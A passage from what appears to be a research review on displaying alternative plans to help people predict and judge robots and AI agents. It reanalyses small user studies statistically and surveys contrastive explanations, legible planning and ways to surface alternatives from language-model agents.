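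The interleaved group's accuracy rose by 25 points between the first and last breakpoints, but the baseline group's rose by 30 without any alternatives, so the alternatives are not needed to explain the improvement. By the last breakpoint, both groups had seen more of the robot's behaviour and less of the job remained. Porteous and colleagues similarly suggest that the baseline group's informedness ratings rose because participants had watched the execution.

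The account also depends on whether participants answered the questions before or after watching the new simulations at each breakpoint. Porteous and colleagues place the questions "after each breakpoint", which could mean either. If participants answered after watching, they had just seen the robot's next action as the first step of the new optimistic plan, so the question tested attention more than prediction. The number of wrong answers makes this order less likely. If they answered before watching, the interleaved group's newest traces came from the previous breakpoint. These were more recent than the upfront group's traces, but none started from the robot's current position.

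### How few people the result depends on

Porteous and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much individuals differed. They also don't say how many options the multiple-choice questions had, so the score expected from guessing is unknown. It would be 25% with four options, which is below every score in the experiment, but 50% with two, which is what the baseline group scored at the first breakpoint.

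The percentages indicate the group sizes. A score of 77.8% requires nine answers or a multiple of nine, 62.5% requires eight or a multiple of eight, and the baseline's scores all fit a group of ten. The ratings after execution also fit groups of nine and eight, since 3.89 is 35 points divided by nine and 3.25 is 26 points divided by eight. But nine, eight and ten add up to 27, not 24. Missing answers could explain the difference. For example, the baseline group might have had seven members, with only five answering some of the questions. Porteous and colleagues mention no missing answers, and the figure of 24 could also be a mistake. The calculations below assume groups of nine, eight and ten.

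On the goal question, six people in each group chose the right goal. The interleaved display scored 75.0%, against 66.7% and 60.0% in the other groups, only because the groups had different sizes. Percentages can be misleading with groups this small, since one person in a group of eight changes the score by 12.5 points.

The upfront group correctly answered 22 of 36 questions about the next action, and the interleaved group 24 of 32. Even if all 68 answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. Each person answered four times, and someone who misunderstood the robot once probably did so again, so these answers provide less evidence than 68 independent ones would.

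Almost all of the difference comes from the third breakpoint. Without it, the upfront group got 19 of 27 answers right (70.4%) and the interleaved group got 17 of 24 (70.8%).

At the third breakpoint itself, seven of eight people in the interleaved group were right and three of nine in the upfront group. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare such small groups. Of the 17 people, ten were right. If the display made no difference, the probability that x of those ten would be in the interleaved group is

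P(x) = C(10, x) × C(7, 8 − x) / C(17, 8),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. For x = 7 this gives 840/24,310. The splits that are even less likely are x = 1, 2 and 8, which add 10, 315 and 45 to the numerator. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,210/24,310, or 0.0498.

That p-value is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the third breakpoint stands out only because it had the widest gap of the four. The simplest correction for making four comparisons is to multiply the p-value by four, which gives about 0.2. The result is also fragile, since one more correct answer in the upfront group would have raised the uncorrected p-value to 0.13.

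Comparing the first and second halves of the execution is more favorable to the paper's account and avoids singling out the most extreme point. Over the first two breakpoints, the upfront group got 13 of 18 answers right and the interleaved group 10 of 16. Over the last two, the upfront group got 9 of 18 and the interleaved group 14 of 16. Fisher's test, which assumes independent answers, gives p ≈ 0.03 for the second half. But each person contributed two answers, and this split was also chosen after the fact, so the evidence is weaker than that, though still enough to make the idea worth testing on more people.

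Another problem is that everyone watched the same execution of the same plan. If the correct action at the third breakpoint happened to conflict with something several of the ten upfront traces had in common, the upfront group would do badly there for a reason unrelated to upfront displays in general. Adding participants would not solve this, because they would all face the same breakpoint. The researchers would have to use several planning problems, or at least several sets of ground conditions for the same one.

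### Confidence and accuracy

The differences in the ratings are more consistent than the differences in accuracy. The upfront group rated its informedness and confidence higher than the other two groups did at all four breakpoints and again at the end. Whether chance could explain this depends on how widely the individual ratings varied. If the standard deviation was 1.2 points, the standard error of the difference between a group of nine and a group of eight would be

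1.2 × √(1/9 + 1/8) ≈ 0.58.

The 1.2-point gap in confidence between the upfront and interleaved groups would then be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Group averages also cannot usually show whether the confident people were the ones who were wrong, but the averages at the third breakpoint give some indication. The nine people in the upfront group had an average confidence of 3.9, or about 35 points in total. Even if the three who answered correctly all gave the maximum of 5, the six who were wrong must have averaged at least about 3.3. Those six were therefore more confident, on average, than the interleaved group, which averaged 2.3 and was nearly always right.

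The fall in confidence in the interleaved group is less certain. With eight people, a drop from 2.8 to 2.1 is five points in total, which could mean that five people each went down by one point or that a couple of people went down sharply. The group's accuracy also rose, by two correct answers. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the group's four confidence scores average 2.5 rather than the reported 2.6.

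If the fall is real, it may be because each new pair of alternatives reminded people that the plan could still change. The informedness ratings fit this idea. By the last breakpoint, the interleaved group had seen at least eight alternatives and the baseline group none, yet the interleaved group rated itself less well informed (2.5 against 3.0). People may judge how much they know partly by how many open questions they have noticed. These explanations are guesses, because the experiment did not ask participants for their reasons.

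The wording of the confidence question, "How confident are you about your answer?", adds some doubt. Porteous and colleagues list it after the informedness rating and before the question about the next action. If participants saw the questions in that order, some may have thought "your answer" meant the rating they had just given. Their responses would then measure how sure they were of feeling informed, which could easily differ from how sure they were of a prediction they had not yet made.

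A confidence rating from 0 to 5 also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. A person who chooses 2 and then answers correctly may have been underconfident, or may have used 2 to mean "fairly sure". Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by asking participants, after they have chosen an action, to give the percentage chance that it is right. They could then compare these percentages with the share of answers that were right.

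Other studies suggest that seeing a plan in advance makes people feel better informed. In *Waypoint* (2026), a study of a planning tool for coding agents, 15 of 16 participants said that the tool's structured plan helped them understand what the agent would do better than the alternative did. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan on its own, with an average rating of 3.88 compared with 3.38. *SHRIMP* (2026) found that people rated a robot system as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when they saw no plan. Both findings are based on users' reports of their own understanding, the kind of measure on which the upfront group did best in 2023.

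Accuracy can also improve without such a rise in confidence. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants predicted a robot's behaviour more accurately after explanatory demonstrations, but overall they were no more certain of their predictions. Certainty rose clearly only for predictions of the final goal, where 96% of the answers were right. The researchers suggest that people may remain unsure about individual actions because several can be equally sensible. This could also apply to the construction robot, since a person may know that it is heading for the far side of the wall but not which square it will enter next.

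### Separating timing, batch size and relevance

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. *Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2021) describes a user study of different ways of presenting the traces and draws nearly the same conclusion. It is an earlier version of the same work and may well report the same participants, so it should not count as a second result. The 2023 paper by Porteous and colleagues has six citations in Scopus, so few researchers have built on it.

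Repeating the same study with more people would still leave the cause unclear, because the upfront and interleaved displays differ in at least three ways, any of which could have helped. The interleaved group saw its traces later, saw fewer at a time, and saw traces that started from the robot's current position.

By the third breakpoint, people in the upfront group also had to recall animations they had watched before the robot started. They may have done badly because they had forgotten the relevant trace, even if it still applied. People differ in how much they can keep in mind, and Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, studied whether designers should account for this when presenting plans. If forgetting was the main problem, a designer could keep the upfront display and let users replay its traces at any time.

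Of the existing studies, *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to separating some of these factors. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover and judged whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. Two were random insertions that participants should have questioned. The researchers had also left some facts out of the briefing, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Without these facts, some sensible actions looked strange.

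One group received the missing facts before the rover started. A second received the same facts in pieces, spread evenly over the execution regardless of what the rover was doing. Three other groups received pieces timed to the actions they explained, and the researchers chose the pieces by a different method for each group. Everyone also had to solve spatial puzzles, to make the task demanding.

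| Explanation | Correct judgements | Actions questioned (2 were wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| Split at random | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Timed to the relevant action | 85.2% to 87.2% | 4.9 to 5.3 |

Splitting the explanation at random made people less accurate than giving it all at once (p = 0.043 and 0.028 on the two measures). Timing the pieces to the rover's actions made people more accurate than either other method (p < 0.001). This suggests that smaller portions do not help by themselves and that relevance to the current step matters. Participants also found the timed explanations less mentally demanding overall.

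The methods differed in how many facts they supplied, which complicates the comparison. One timed method supplied three facts, another six, and the third five, the same number as the explanation at the start. The third method still reached 85.2%, so the difference in quantity is unlikely to explain the whole result. Zakershahrak and colleagues also discarded 56 of their 150 participants for failing to spot the two random actions, so they filtered people by their performance on the task they were measuring. They kept between 18 and 20 people in each group of 30, so the filter removed similar numbers from every group.

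The study gives only indirect support to Porteous and colleagues' account of relevance, because the rover had one plan and the explanations were facts about how it worked. Participants also judged actions as they saw them and never had to predict the next one. The penalty for showing plan traces early might be larger than for showing facts early, since a trace can become impossible during the mission while a fact about the camera stays true throughout.

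*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of household robots with explicit goals and beliefs, found that people wanted an explanation more when the robot's behaviour surprised them. This gives some independent support for offering information at breakpoints. But a breakpoint marks something the planner did not predict, which the user may have expected. For example, a foreman who knows that the site is full of rubble won't be surprised when the robot finds some, and may be more puzzled when it drives straight on.

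In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people who watched an agent's work one step at a time said this helped them catch problems they would otherwise have missed. They compared each step with what they would have done themselves. This display also showed only one course of action, so we can't tell from the study whether alternatives would have helped at the same moments.

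A system can also show small, relevant portions of a plan before execution. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024) describes Polaris, a system whose plan viewer stops at the first condition. The user picks one of the possible results from a menu and sees only that branch, up to the next condition. She can also click on an action to see the world state it would produce. Comparing this viewer with the upfront display would show how much of the benefit of interleaving comes from breaking the plan tree into manageable parts.

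A fuller experiment could use five conditions that each differ from another in one respect.

| Condition | Display |
|---|---|
| Upfront | Ten traces from the original start, all before execution |
| Replayable | As upfront, but users can watch any trace again at a breakpoint |
| Paired | The same ten traces before execution, in pairs with a break after each |
| Spread | The same five pairs, one at the start and one at each breakpoint |
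| Interleaved | Two traces at the start and two at each breakpoint, drawn from the robot's current position |

Comparing the upfront and replayable conditions would show how much people had forgotten. Comparing upfront with paired would isolate the effect of batch size, and comparing paired with spread would isolate the effect of timing. Comparing spread with interleaved would show whether starting from the current position helps, which is the central claim in Porteous and colleagues' explanation. Any effect of pausing the robot would be the same in both of these conditions.

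Every group, including the baseline, should see the radial tree. The baseline group in the 2023 experiment didn't see it, so any advantage over that group could have come from the tree instead of the traces. Participants should predict the next action before they watch any new simulation, and the researchers should decide in advance which comparison matters most.

Such an experiment would need far more people. If the true accuracies were 61.1% and 75.0%, and each person made one prediction, it would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. Asking each person for several predictions would reduce that number by an amount that depends on how similar each person's answers are.

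## Other experiments on predicting and judging an agent from alternatives

The 2023 experiment varied when people saw the alternatives. Other researchers have tested whether it helps to see an agent's plan next to another course of action at all. They usually call this a contrastive explanation, which answers "why A rather than B?" by comparing the two. People seem to want such comparisons. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), 15 people watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions, 151 of which had this form. The most common type, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a certain action rather than leaving it out.

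In most of these studies, the alternative is a choice the agent rejected, whereas the construction robot's alternatives were contingency plans. From a rejected choice, a user can learn something about the agent's priorities or the limits of the task. Whether this information helps depends on what the user has to do with it.

### Judging whether a plan suits the user

The clearest gain comes from Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. Their simulated robot delivers packages inside a building. It tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas, and it picks the route with the lowest weighted cost:

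C = k₁ × time + k₂ × collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness.

The robot may weigh the three concerns differently from the user. To explain a route, the planner looks for the best overall alternative that improves on each concern in turn. A message then describes what each alternative would gain and lose. For example, another route might take five minutes less but raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4, a tradeoff that was not worthwhile under the robot's weights.

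Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In the example, the five minutes are worth $300, so the faster route is better if a collision costs less than $750.

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept the 99 who gave valid answers. Each person judged three routes planned by a robot. Everyone saw each route with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 people also saw one to three alternatives. The robot's route was the best one for the participant's priorities in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities.

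The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds are not probabilities. Their regression puts the log-odds of a correct answer at

0.75 + 1.34e − 1.01m,

where e is 1 if the person saw alternatives and m is 1 if the robot's priorities differed from hers. For a typical participant and question, this gives the following chances of being right.

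| | Robot shared the user's priorities | Robot had other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Route only | 68% | 44% |
| Route and alternatives | 89% | 75% |

When the robot's priorities differed from theirs, people who saw only the route scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps they tended to accept a route when they had nothing to compare it with. They were no less confident in these cases (the estimated difference was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4). Seeing alternatives raised confidence by 0.42 points, and accuracy also rose in this experiment.

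The task suited the explanation very well. If any displayed alternative is cheaper at the user's prices, the robot's route cannot be the best, and the user can check this with a calculator. If none is cheaper, the robot's route may still not be the best, because the best route may be missing from the display. Real users also rarely know what a collision is worth to them in dollars. Participants did not have to predict which route the robot would take through a new building, so the experiment tested only their judgement of a plan.

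### Learning which goals conflict

Users may need to know what they would have to give up before they can decide what they want. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations that give users this information without showing an alternative plan.

In one of their tasks, a parent has an afternoon to drive relatives around and do the shopping. Suppose she can take a friend to the sports centre, a child to a music lesson or a grandmother to the supermarket, and has time for any two of these trips but not all three. The three trips form a minimal unsolvable goal subset, a set of goals that no plan can achieve in full but that becomes achievable if any one goal is dropped. If the current plan covers the friend and the child, and the user asks why it leaves out the grandmother, the answer is that the parent would have to give up one of the other two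 trips. This holds for every possible plan, whereas a single alternative plan would show only one of the trips she could give up.

In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) first tried this on six planning researchers. The three who could ask questions each scored 9 out of 14 possible points. The other three, one of whom gave up early, averaged 7.3.

The larger study recruited 40 people online for each of three tasks. The participants chose some goals, received a plan that met them, and then revised their choice. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and high scores earned a bonus. Half of the participants could ask why a plan left out a goal.

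These people found clearly better plans in the task about the parent's afternoon. The advantage was smaller in the other two tasks. In the task about delivering packages with limited fuel, it appeared only after about 12 minutes. In the Mars rover task, it lasted until about the 21st minute, and both groups ended near 80% of the maximum score. Eifler and colleagues base these comparisons on plotted averages and confidence intervals.

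The researchers' selection of participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They removed 11 people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and only two from the comparison group, for not completing the study properly. Nine of the 11 were among the first 29 people to try the explanations in the delivery task. If people who ignored the explanations were also less motivated, removing them would raise the group's average even if the explanations had no effect. The researchers removed nobody from the task about a parent's afternoon, but 14 of its 20 explanation users had already done the delivery task and passed the same screening.

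Participants who used the explanations were generally more satisfied with their results, and on average they rated the explanations at least 5.5 out of 7 for helpfulness. But they rated their certainty about which goals could go together only slightly higher than the comparison group did, even though the explanations described exactly this. Of the questions asked, this one was the closest to measuring informedness.

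Eifler and colleagues also asked the comparison group what explanations they would have liked. Seven people wanted to know which goals conflicted. Thirteen had questions about the rules that a contrast between goals would not have answered, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

### Letting the user choose the contrast

Krarup and colleagues built a system in 2021 in which the user's question determines the alternative plan. If she asks why the plan includes a certain action, the system adds a constraint that forbids the action, solves the problem again and displays the new plan beside the original. She can then question the new plan, and the system adds another constraint. The system therefore doesn't have to predict which of many alternatives interests her.

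The method can also reveal that the first plan was not the best one. When Krarup and colleagues tested it on 840 randomly generated questions, some of the resulting plans were better than the originals. The planner found no answer to 86 of the questions within the time limit, usually three minutes.

All 20 participants in the user study saw a contrasting plan, so the study did not test whether seeing one improves understanding. Ten also saw the differences between the plans highlighted, along with the costs. These ten had a median satisfaction with the explanations of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group. No participant had to predict or judge anything with a correct answer.

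Even the difference in satisfaction is less certain than it looks. Krarup and colleagues report a t-value of 5.57 and a p-value of 0.0000001. With 20 independent observations, that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003. The reported p-value fits about 160 observations, so they probably counted every answer to every rating question as if it came from a different person.

In *RADAR-X*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues measured whether people accepted a plan after it was explained. They asked 35 students to choose a plan for a delivery problem, then suggested a different one that looked impossible because the briefing had left out two facts. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan. They received one of the missing facts, and the other if they asked again. The remaining 20 asked why the system preferred its plan to all others,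 and received both facts at once.

83% of the first group accepted the plan, compared with 42% of the second. The second figure may be a mistake, since eight people out of 20 would be 40% and nine would be 45%. The students also chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. The first group's explanations were both contrastive and in smaller pieces, so either feature could explain the higher acceptance rate.

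Acceptance is also a poor measure of understanding. The suggested plan was sound, so accepting it was reasonable once a student knew the missing facts. The researchers would have had to include some bad plans to find out whether the explanations helped students evaluate plans.

### Inferring an agent's preferences

A reinforcement-learning agent learns its behaviour from rewards and often has no explicit plan that an interface could display. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, produced alternatives by simulation instead. Their agents drove a car on a motorway. At selected moments, the program forced the agent to take its second-best action and then let it drive normally for seven more steps. Viewers saw the actual and the alternative car moving apart in the same video. To find informative moments, the researchers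 looked for large values of

|V(s) − V(s′)|,

where s and s′ are the situations at the end of the two courses and V is the agent's own estimate of how good a situation is.

Participants watched four scenes for each of three agents, then answered questions about which of two things the agent prioritized, such as driving fast or changing lanes. One group saw ordinary clips, and a second saw the alternatives. A third saw bar charts that split the agent's expected reward into its sources, and a fourth saw both the alternatives and the charts.

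| Display | People | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 27 | 31% | – |
| Alternatives | 30 | 42% | 4.04 |
| Reward charts | 31 | 45% | 3.80 |
| Both | 27 | 64% | 4.03 |

The combination was significantly better than each of the other displays. The researchers report no test of the alternatives against ordinary clips, so it is uncertain whether the alternatives help without the charts. A second study, in which 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, gave similar scores of 40%, 48% and 63%. Participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have contributed to its score.

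Amitai and colleagues say that the alternatives and the charts are each better than guessing, even when shown alone. If a question has two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, and only alternatives and charts together score higher than that. Amitai and colleagues could be right if participants also had a third option, such as "equally", which would lower the score expected from guessing.

It makes sense that the two displays work better together. A car that moves into the right-hand lane may be rewarded for being in that lane or for changing lanes. A video of the car staying in its original lane doesn't show which, because the car then misses both rewards. The chart shows the two rewards separately, and the video shows what each action leads to.

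Participants who saw only the alternatives were just as confident as those who saw both displays, although they got far fewer answers right. In the second study, people did best with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the alternatives alone first. One participant called the combination "too confusing".

### Trust without better performance

*Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) found a similar gap in a cooperative task. Sixty people each worked with a computer-controlled partner in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Half of them could see the partner's intentions, from its overall goal down to its next movement. Everyone played 50 rounds of 50 seconds.

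The people who saw the intentions trusted the partner more (p = 0.028) and thought it contributed more to the team (p = 0.019), but their scores were not detectably different from the other group's (p = 0.37). The display also increased the partner's perceived contribution more than its measured contribution. At least some of the extra trust was therefore not based on better results.

The display may still have been useful. People who saw the partner's intentions pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046) without scoring detectably worse, so they may have wasted less effort. They may also have predicted the partner better but been unable to benefit from it, since teams tended to score higher when the human did more of the work. Le Guillou and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the partner's next move, and they showed only its current intentions, without alternatives.

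They had expected higher scores partly because of an earlier study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). In that study, an agent gave the operators of several unmanned vehicles a main plan and a backup for each mission. Operators performed better when the agent displayed more of its reasoning. Because the operators always saw both plans, the study doesn't show whether seeing the backup itself helped.

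More trust can do harm when the agent is wrong. Le Guillou and colleagues compare their findings with *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct. Many people in Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment said they understood an AI that they could barely predict. Neither study was about alternative plans, but they show that an explanation can make people more willing to rely on a system without helping them notice its mistakes.

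### Choosing actions that are easy to predict

All of these methods give the user more information about the agent's behaviour without changing it. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues changed the behaviour instead, by having the robot choose its first few actions so that an observer can guess the rest.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to visit five targets in any order. The shortest route starts with target 5. An observer would then expect target 4 next, but couldn't predict the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 because several orders are about equally short. If the robot starts with target 1 instead, the whole route is longer, but the observer can predict after one step that the robot will visit 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order.

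A plan's t-predictability is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions will correctly infer all the others:

Pₜ(a) = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ).

Here a is the plan, T is its length, S is the starting state and G is the goal. To estimate this probability, Fisac and colleagues assume that observers expect cheap continuations more than expensive ones. If the rest of the plan costs c, and the possible ways to finish the task have costs c₁, c₂ and so on, then

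Pₜ(a) = e^(−βc) / (e^(−βc₁) + e^(−βc₂) + …),

where β expresses how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Suppose that β is 1, that after target 5 the three best ways to finish cost 10, 10.2 and 10.5, and that all others cost far more. The best one then has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.82 + 0.61) ≈ 0.41. If the three best ways to finish after target 1 cost 11, 14 and 15, the best one has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 0.94. The gap to the second-best continuation matters more than how cheap the best one is.

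Fisac and colleagues tested this online and analysed the answers of 200 people. Each participant watched robots visit zero, one or two targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Each robot had planned for an observer who would see zero, one or two actions. People generally predicted best when the number of targets they saw matched the number the robot had planned for. The result was unclear only after two targets, when people's success did not differ significantly between robots that had planned for one and robots that had planned for two. Across layouts and conditions, people's success rates correlated strongly with the probabilities from the formula (r = 0.87).

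The researchers picked the 15 layouts from 270 random ones, partly because they expected the method to produce large gains on them, so the average benefit in other tasks would probably be smaller. People who saw two targets predicted the 2-predictable robot well but found its detours irritating, and one complained that it "mostly starts out in the worst way".

In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot. The robot drove to five targets in turn, and the participant had to steer a toy robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets before the real one reached them. Participants succeeded more often with the 1-predictable robot than with one that took the shortest route (p < 0.001). They also visited the targets in the correct order more often (p < 0.01), and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. Tested prediction, joint performance and preference all improved, which is rare in this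 literature, though the sample was small.

The construction robot could use this strategy only in part. It can choose the order in which it clears squares, but whatever it does first, an observer cannot tell from that choice whether there is rock on a square that nobody has inspected. The robot could inspect the doubtful squares first to settle the rest of its route early. This would extend the method to branched plans but require extra driving, and the two studies did not test it.

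### Testing predictions of language models

Researchers have begun to apply prediction tests to language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants see a question, a model's answer to it and a related yes/no question. They guess how the model will answer the related question, first without an explanation of the model's reasoning and then with one. They also rate their confidence each time, which can show whether an explanation raises confidence without improving accuracy. Participants are told to guess the model's answer even if they think it is wrong, because they might otherwise give the answer they believe is correct.

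That test concerns single answers. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used a task closer to predicting an agent's plan. The agent followed a script and was not a language model. People saw three complete runs by the agent in a grid world, then the first part of another run, and predicted the next five steps. The three runs had much the same purpose as representative traces.

Users' predictions would be harder to score in this format for a language-model agent, because it may act differently each time it faces the same situation. If it would search the files in six runs out of ten and start editing in the other four, even a user who understood it perfectly could predict its next action only 60% of the time. Researchers could address this by running the agent many times from the same point and asking users how likely each action is.

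### Where contrast helps

The evidence for showing contrasting plans is strongest for tasks that require comparison. Someone deciding whether a route suits them has to know what other routes would offer, and someone choosing between goals has to know which of them conflict. A single plan doesn't show this. Seeing contrasting plans is less useful on its own for working out what an agent values, because people did well at that only when they also saw the sources of its reward. Contrast would not help much with questions about the basic rules of the task.

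These studies provide no direct evidence that seeing rejected plans helps users predict an agent's next action, and there is reason to expect only a small benefit. When the delivery robot turns down a route that saves five minutes but adds 0.4 expected collisions, the user learns that it treats a collision as at least as bad as a 12.5-minute delay. Because this is only a lower limit, she still could not tell which route the robot would choose in another building where the faster route saved 20 minutes per expected collision. Several comparisons would narrow the range, but she would have to do the arithmetic and remember the result. If the robot's actions depend on what it finds along the way, she needs to see what it would do in each case instead.

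## Alternatives from language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has only a result and a log of its steps, not a branched plan, so the designer has to get the alternatives from another source. That source limits what the designer can truthfully tell users about the alternatives.

### Correct answers that don't suit the user

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher planning a field trip. She asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. She checks that the agent's price matches the aquarium's website and fits her budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, the aquarium demands a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

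The price was task-valid, since it satisfied the instructions the teacher gave, but it wasn't user-valid, because it didn't suit her circumstances. She had mentioned the children's ages because she expected them to affect the price, but it never occurred to her that residency would. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, since both prices fit the request and the agent can't learn from the aquarium's website where her students live.

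This decision point falls between a contingency and a choice. Where the children live is a fact, like rubble on a building site, so the agent's preferences should not settle it. But the agent has no sensing action that would reveal it. Only the teacher can supply the observation, and she will do so only if she learns that it matters.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues propose an "agentic path map", a display of the paths the agent did not take, which the user reviews after the agent has finished. The agent could instead stop to ask the user about each decision, but a long task involves too many small ones. It could guess from a profile of the user, but the profile will always lack some facts. It could also list its assumptions, but the user would then have to work out what would change if one were wrong.

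*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 12 people asked the web agent Magentic-UI whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. The agent assumed that the family lived outside the state. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

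### Four ways to obtain alternatives

The simplest method is to ask the model for a plan several times. Its answers vary, so some of the plans will probably differ. The display can present them as plans the model wrote, but not as plans the agent would follow. If eight out of ten plans include a step, that shows how often the model proposes it, not how likely it is to be right.

Sampling also does not reveal an assumption that all the samples share. Magentic-UI consistently treated users as non-residents at the aquarium, where users have to tick a box to claim residency. It consistently treated them as residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. Ten plans for the aquarium trip might therefore all lead to the same price, and a user could easily take this as confirmation that the price is right.

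An agent can also carry out each sampled plan. Oota and colleagues tested a "search" mode that generates roughly three plans per task, executes them all and has a model pick the best result. The display can then show what happened in each run, but a better result may be due to luck rather than a better plan. When they allowed the best of four planning modes three retries, the difference between using it alone and having all four to choose from was between −2.5 and 2.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. Without the retries, having four modes had seemed to offer a clear advantage.

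A plan's apparent quality is also a weak predictor of whether it will work. When a language model rated the quality of each plan on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, its ratings correlated with success at 0.18 or less. If a display ranks sampled plans by such ratings, users may wrongly assume that the top plan is the most likely to succeed.

A designer can instead tell the agent to list its options whenever it makes an important choice. If the agent writes the list before choosing, the options are in its context and could affect the choice, though this doesn't prove that it seriously considered all of them. If it writes the list afterwards, it may invent some options to satisfy the request. The method also depends on the agent recognising that it is making a choice. An agent that leaves a residency box unticked, for example, may not see this as a choice and so may list no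 options.

The third method is to run the task again with a different choice. This supports the strongest claim about an alternative, because the agent has followed it and the user can see where it led. For their experiment on how many alternatives to show, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues had a data-analysis agent carry out two analyses in nine versions each, varying choices such as the statistical model. In both analyses, some versions found a positive effect and others a negative one.

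Human experts had specified those versions in advance, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can find the important choices itself. The researchers also used a language model to write the reasons displayed beside each choice. Those reasons may be sensible, but they are not a record of why the data-analysis agent acted as it did.

Reruns can mislead if the designer runs each version only once. Liu and colleagues compared coding agents with and without a standard plan. Without the plan, an agent using GPT-5 mini fixed 34 software issues that it had failed to fix with the plan. When the researchers repeated the runs to account for random variation, this difference was consistent for only four of the 34 issues. A display based on single runs would have attributed the other 30 fixes to the missing plan as well. Reruns also take time and money, and a designer can't safely rerun a step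 such as buying tickets.

The last method is to search the log for options the agent mentioned but did not pursue. This takes little effort and can't add anything that was not already in the log, but it misses every choice the agent made without writing it down. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, used a language model to label the behaviour in 300 runs by three agents. Explicit acts of deciding, such as selecting among options, made up at most 2.8% of the labelled behaviour for any agent. Their scheme counts some choices of strategy as planning, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a designer who relies on stated decisions will find few alternatives to display.

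For the teacher's trip, the four methods would justify different labels.

| Method | A label the display could truthfully use |
|---|---|
| Sampling plans | "The agent also wrote a plan that uses non-resident tickets." |
| Listing options | "Before choosing resident tickets, the agent listed non-resident tickets as an option." |
| Rerunning the task | "When told that the children were not residents, the agent found this price." |
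| Searching the log | "The agent mentioned non-resident tickets but did not pursue them." |

Only the rerun is certain to show the teacher a second price. She can learn from the other labels that residency may matter, which might be enough to make her check.

### Eight design decisions

Designers can present alternatives in many ways. To organise these, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues searched for papers on ten related topics, including decision trees, counterfactual explanations and multiverse analysis, in which researchers run many defensible versions of one analysis. They found 2,402 papers, kept 56 that described interactive systems for displaying several options, and derived eight dimensions from them. The right-hand column below applies these dimensions to the aquarium trip, assuming that the price depends on residency and on whether the class goes on a weekday or at the weekend.

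| Dimension | Question for the designer | Possible answer for the aquarium trip |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Why show alternatives? | To let the teacher use what she knows about her students |
| Structure | How do the decisions relate to each other? | They are independent, so there are four combinations |
| Actor | Who produces and selects the alternatives? | The agent finds the prices and the teacher selects one |
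| Timing | When do they appear? | All at once, after the search and before the purchase |
| Quantity | How many appear at first? | All four |
| Explanations | What else should the display include? | How much each decision changes the price |
| Visualization | How should it arrange them? | As a grid, with residency in rows and days in columns |
| Interactions | What can the user do? | Open the source of a price or ask about another date |

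Suppose the agent finds these totals:

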